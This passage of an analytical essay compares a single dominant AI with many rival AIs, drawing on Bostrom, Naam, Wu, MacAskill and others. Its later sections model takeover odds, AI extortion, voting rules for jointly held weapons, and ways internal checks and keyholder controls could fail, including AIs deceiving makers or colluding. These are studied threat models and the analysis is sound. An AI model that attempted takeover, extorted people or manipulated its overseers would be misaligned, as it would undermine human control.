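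Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and takes no position on whether worldwide surveillance and strong global governance would be good overall. The vulnerability might also be temporary. If AIs learned to detect a new virus within hours and protect everyone within days, easy access to viruses would matter much less. The world would then no longer need the singleton, but might be unable to get rid of it.

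### What nobody outside could correct

A country with a ruinous government today usually falls behind its neighbours. Its people emigrate if they can, foreign inventions and ideas get in, and reformers can copy happier countries. Bostrom accepted in a 2005 note that none of this would help against a bad singleton, because there would be no other country. With good enough surveillance, such a regime might last forever.

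Suppose that a country has about a 20 per cent chance per century of falling under a terrible government, and that terrible governments last a century on average. About one country in six would then have one at any given time. Suppose also that a singleton has only a 1 per cent chance per century of turning terrible, but never recovers if it does. For about the first 1,800 years, the singleton would be less likely to be terrible than a country's government. After about 6,900 years, it would more likely than not have turned terrible. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore reasonably choose the singleton, but someone who gives equal weight to the distant future should be much more worried about it.

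An aligned singleton could still be a tyranny if it served only the people who built it. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objects for this reason to plans in which a trustworthy group gets powerful AI first. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) he discusses Scott Alexander's "plan C", under which safety-minded companies build very dangerous AI as quickly as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He claims only medium confidence, but any group near the front could use the same assumption to justify racing, including the groups that others are racing to stop.

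*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, adds several dangers of having a single dominant AI. The top position in an all-powerful organisation would be the greatest prize in history, so ruthless people would have the most reason to compete for it. Rival states that saw a takeover coming might attack first, with nuclear weapons if necessary. A single organisation would also probably test its AI less thoroughly than a whole industry would. Today, the public often finds faults in released models that the companies' own testers missed. If a singleton were deceiving its makers, fewer people and AIs would be looking for signs of it.

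### The case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction author, would accept a lot of disorder to avoid concentrating power in a single AI. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam, 2026) contrasts a Singleton world, which is safe only if one AI's design is perfect, with a Plural world, in which almost everyone has powerful AI and people can protect themselves. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world, but he argues that every technology has had those and most have still made life better. He also argues that some of the last century's worst catastrophes came from giving too much power to one person, government or group. He therefore thinks those who want a singleton must prove their case with very strong evidence, "not just hypotheticals".

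In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, a November 2026 interview, Naam explains how a world with several AI systems might protect itself. He says hospitals, power companies and small websites need good AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Competition between companies makes a monopoly less likely, and models that anyone can download reduce that risk further. He would also like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. Naam's family lived under a dictatorship in Egypt before moving to America when he was three, and he worries that the proposed measures against misuse could themselves lead to totalitarianism.

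History supports him less clearly than he suggests. Nobody has ever lived under a singleton, so there is no direct evidence of what one would be like. The worst tyrannies of the twentieth century were states with rivals, and the rivals helped to end some of them, which is a good reason to fear a tyranny that has none. But rivalry between great powers also led to the First World War. European powers competed for centuries while they conquered the Americas and Australia, and their competition did not save the people who lived there. If superintelligent AIs were to people what those empires were to the peoples they conquered, having several of them might not protect us.

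Naam's rule about the burden of proof works well for technologies whose harms people can repair. Cars killed many people before they had seat belts, but plenty of people survived to demand seat belts. If the first clear proof that a plural world is too dangerous is an engineered plague, it will come too late. In a comment on Naam's first essay, Rod Deyo makes a related point by asking readers to imagine a world with a "wonderful diversity" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Giving AI to defenders helps most with software, because everyone can install the same fix. It helps less when defenders have to vaccinate billions of people and an attacker has to infect only a few.

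In the interview, Naam says he would change his mind if he believed "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Rival superintelligences that ran the world would be far more likely to pose such a risk than the models of 2026, so his case is stronger for today's industry than for the world after a hand-off. He also imagines power spread among billions of people, but nearly everyone could be powerless even with ten rival AIs in charge. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, writes that a handful of superintelligent systems would in effect control everything, including "the robot armies" and "the information people see".

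Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, does consider a world in which AIs already hold power. Wu concludes that people would do better with several AIs than with one in each of three cases:

- In the worst case, no AI cares about people. A single AI could exterminate them at will, but a rival might stop an extermination that benefited its enemy. The AIs might also be too busy with one another to bother with people.
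- In the best case, every AI wants to help. One of them might still misunderstand what people want and, for example, keep everyone happy with drugs. The others could restrain it under rules that they and people had agreed in advance.
- In between, some AIs help people and others don't. People could join the helpful ones and try to reform the rest, whereas a single half-friendly AI would leave them nothing to do but wait.

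Each comparison is plausible, but the number of AIs changes how likely each case is. If every AI has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, the best case is 90 per cent likely with one AI and 35 per cent likely with ten. People could therefore be safer with one AI even if Wu is right about all three cases. The worst case also depends on the AIs being unable to agree on how to divide what people own. Wu's preference rests partly on the value judgement that it is better to have fought for one's future and lost than to have had no say in it.

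*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that having several AIs deserves more study, without trying to prove that it would be better or more likely. Its most useful suggestion is that AI could make voluntary agreement much easier. People often miss deals that would benefit everyone because it takes effort to find partners, agree on terms and make sure that all sides comply. A personal AI could search constantly for such deals, negotiate them with other people's AIs, and test beforehand whether each side would keep its word. People might then solve many of Bostrom's coordination problems without a ruler.

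Making agreements easier to reach could work well for fishing quotas or pollution, and perhaps for arms control. It would not stop someone who wanted to destroy a city and had no interest in a deal. It therefore weakens Bostrom's argument about arms races more than his argument about weapons that are easy to make.

### Trade and threats between different values

Trade between AIs with different values could greatly reduce the number of aligned AIs that people need. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider how groups that disagree about what is good might all get most of what they want. In one example, a majority has ordinary ideas about a good life, and a small group wants as much happiness in the universe as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the small group takes the other galaxies, each gets a future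 it considers nearly perfect.

Trade works best when the two sides want different things, or when one is easy to satisfy. It works badly between groups that care about the same resources and disagree about how to use them. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two people who worship different gods with a third who cares mostly about the environment. The two worshippers have more in common with each other, but either could gain more from a deal with the environmentalist.

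A misaligned AI that wanted to turn all matter into one kind of object would be a poor trading partner for another AI of the same sort. But it might sell the Earth to an aligned AI for a slightly larger planet elsewhere, because it wouldn't care which planet it had. One aligned AI with a modest share of power might therefore be able to buy people safety. This would move the ten-AI world towards the 65 per cent in the table, if the AIs respected the aligned AI's property and kept their promises. Moorhouse and MacAskill think superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, which is possible but far from certain.

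Threats could undo all of this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he would have preferred a world without Alice. An AI that cares about people is vulnerable to the same extortion and probably less willing to extort others, so it could lose much of what it owns even if nobody carries out a threat.

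The threats that AIs do carry out could be far worse. Suppose they use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and a unit of deliberate suffering counts for as much as a hundred units of good. The suffering would then outweigh all the good that the other 99 per cent could produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this prospect is serious enough to justify substantial efforts to prevent threats. They also doubt that all sides would agree to laws against threats, perhaps because an AI that expects to gain from extortion has a reason to vote against such laws.

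A single ruling AI would have nobody within reach to threaten it, but concentrating power makes it less likely that good values are represented at all. Suppose one in a hundred possible rulers had values that would lead to an excellent future. The chance that at least one ruler had them would be 1 per cent with a single ruler and about 10 per cent with ten, and with a thousand it would be almost certain. Trade could then give those values much more influence than their small share of power suggests. This depends on what the majority allows, because six AIs out of ten could ban something that mattered greatly to the other four, even if allowing it would barely affect the six.

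In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill suggests training superintelligent AIs to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and building institutions that let people make credible contracts with them. Suppose an AI can either have 5 per cent of the world's resources for certain or attempt a takeover with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything. An AI that wants as much as possible on average will attempt the takeover. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of what it owns, it will take the 5 per cent, because √0.05 is about 0.22 and the expected satisfaction from the takeover is only 0.2. Such an AI would be less dangerous even if its goals were otherwise wrong. But developers would have to succeed in training it to be averse to risk, and an AI that owned nothing would have little to lose by attempting a takeover.

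### Several AIs under one set of rules

People may not have to choose between complete rivalry and a single mind in charge of everything. A singleton can contain many independent agents, so several AIs could run different countries, companies or laboratories under one set of rules that they enforced together and that forbade war, extortion and weapons of mass destruction. The vulnerable world argument requires only reliable action against acts that nearly everybody condemns and against disputes that could devastate civilisation, which would leave taxes, customs and most laws alone.

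Such an arrangement would keep much of the experimentation and mutual criticism of a plural world. Its safety would depend on how many AIs had to agree before anyone could use force. Suppose ten AIs jointly hold the only serious weapons, each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and the misaligned ones vote together.

| Votes needed to use force | Chance that misaligned AIs can misuse it | Chance that aligned AIs can't use it when they should |
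|---|---|---|
| Two | 26% | about 1 in 100 million |
| Six | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Nine | about 1 in 100 million | 26% |

Requiring six of the ten votes keeps the risk of both failures low. But no voting rule can make up for alignment that usually fails. If each AI has only a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the misaligned ones have at least six votes and can use joint control to rule. Requiring all ten votes would reduce their chance of control to 35 per cent, but the aligned AIs could then almost never act against a violator.

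The table assumes that the rules bind everyone. Wu expects each AI to obey because the others could punish or eliminate it if it didn't, but that threat wouldn't deter an AI that had secretly become strong enough to beat them all. The arrangement would therefore still need inspections and remain open to surprise attack. It would also fail if all the AIs shared a flaw, since they would break the rules together or agree to change them.

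Some danger of tyranny would also remain. Bostrom calls a surveillance system that exists but is not yet in full use "turnkey totalitarianism", because whoever later gains control of it could quickly put it to full use. A world government with a narrow mandate could also give itself a broader one. To make this harder, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information the job requires. Even then, people would have nowhere to escape to if all those parties agreed on something terrible.

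### One AI with divided powers

People could instead build a single AI and divide its powers internally. One part might propose plans, another judge them and a third control the machinery, much as a constitution separates the legislature, courts and police. Wu recommends splitting an AI that does complex work into weaker subsystems, with connections that people can easily cut. Since all the parts would belong to one system, they would not form rival armies or race each other.

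Engineers already build some software by limiting what each component can do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, the small core of an operating system, in which each component can use only the memory and other resources it has explicit permission for. An intruder who takes over one component therefore gains only that component's powers. Mathematicians have proved that the separation holds, and vehicles and other autonomous systems running seL4 have withstood expert attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

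The proof covers what each part can access, not whether its advice is honest. A planning system could do great harm by persuading the others to approve a bad plan, and if all the parts came from the same training, they might find the same bad arguments convincing. Wu argues that one AI could keep its secrets better than a human organisation because its subsystems would have the same interests as the whole and so would never betray it. If so, none of them would report it to people either. Internal checks would work only if the parts had different goals, or at least separate training, and the parts would then begin to resemble a group of rival systems.

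Another approach would let a person decide which of an AI's answers to release. The Foresight essay describes encryption that lets an AI work on data without being able to read either the data or its own answers, which only someone with the key can unlock. The technique is still far too slow for large AI systems. If it became practical, it would prevent an AI from acting on its conclusions without permission, but the keyholder would become the main target of bribes, threats and deception, including from the AI. A single keyholder could also become a dictator. Dividing the key among many people would make that less likely, but they might take too long to agree in an emergency, or approve whatever the AI recommended because none of them could judge it.
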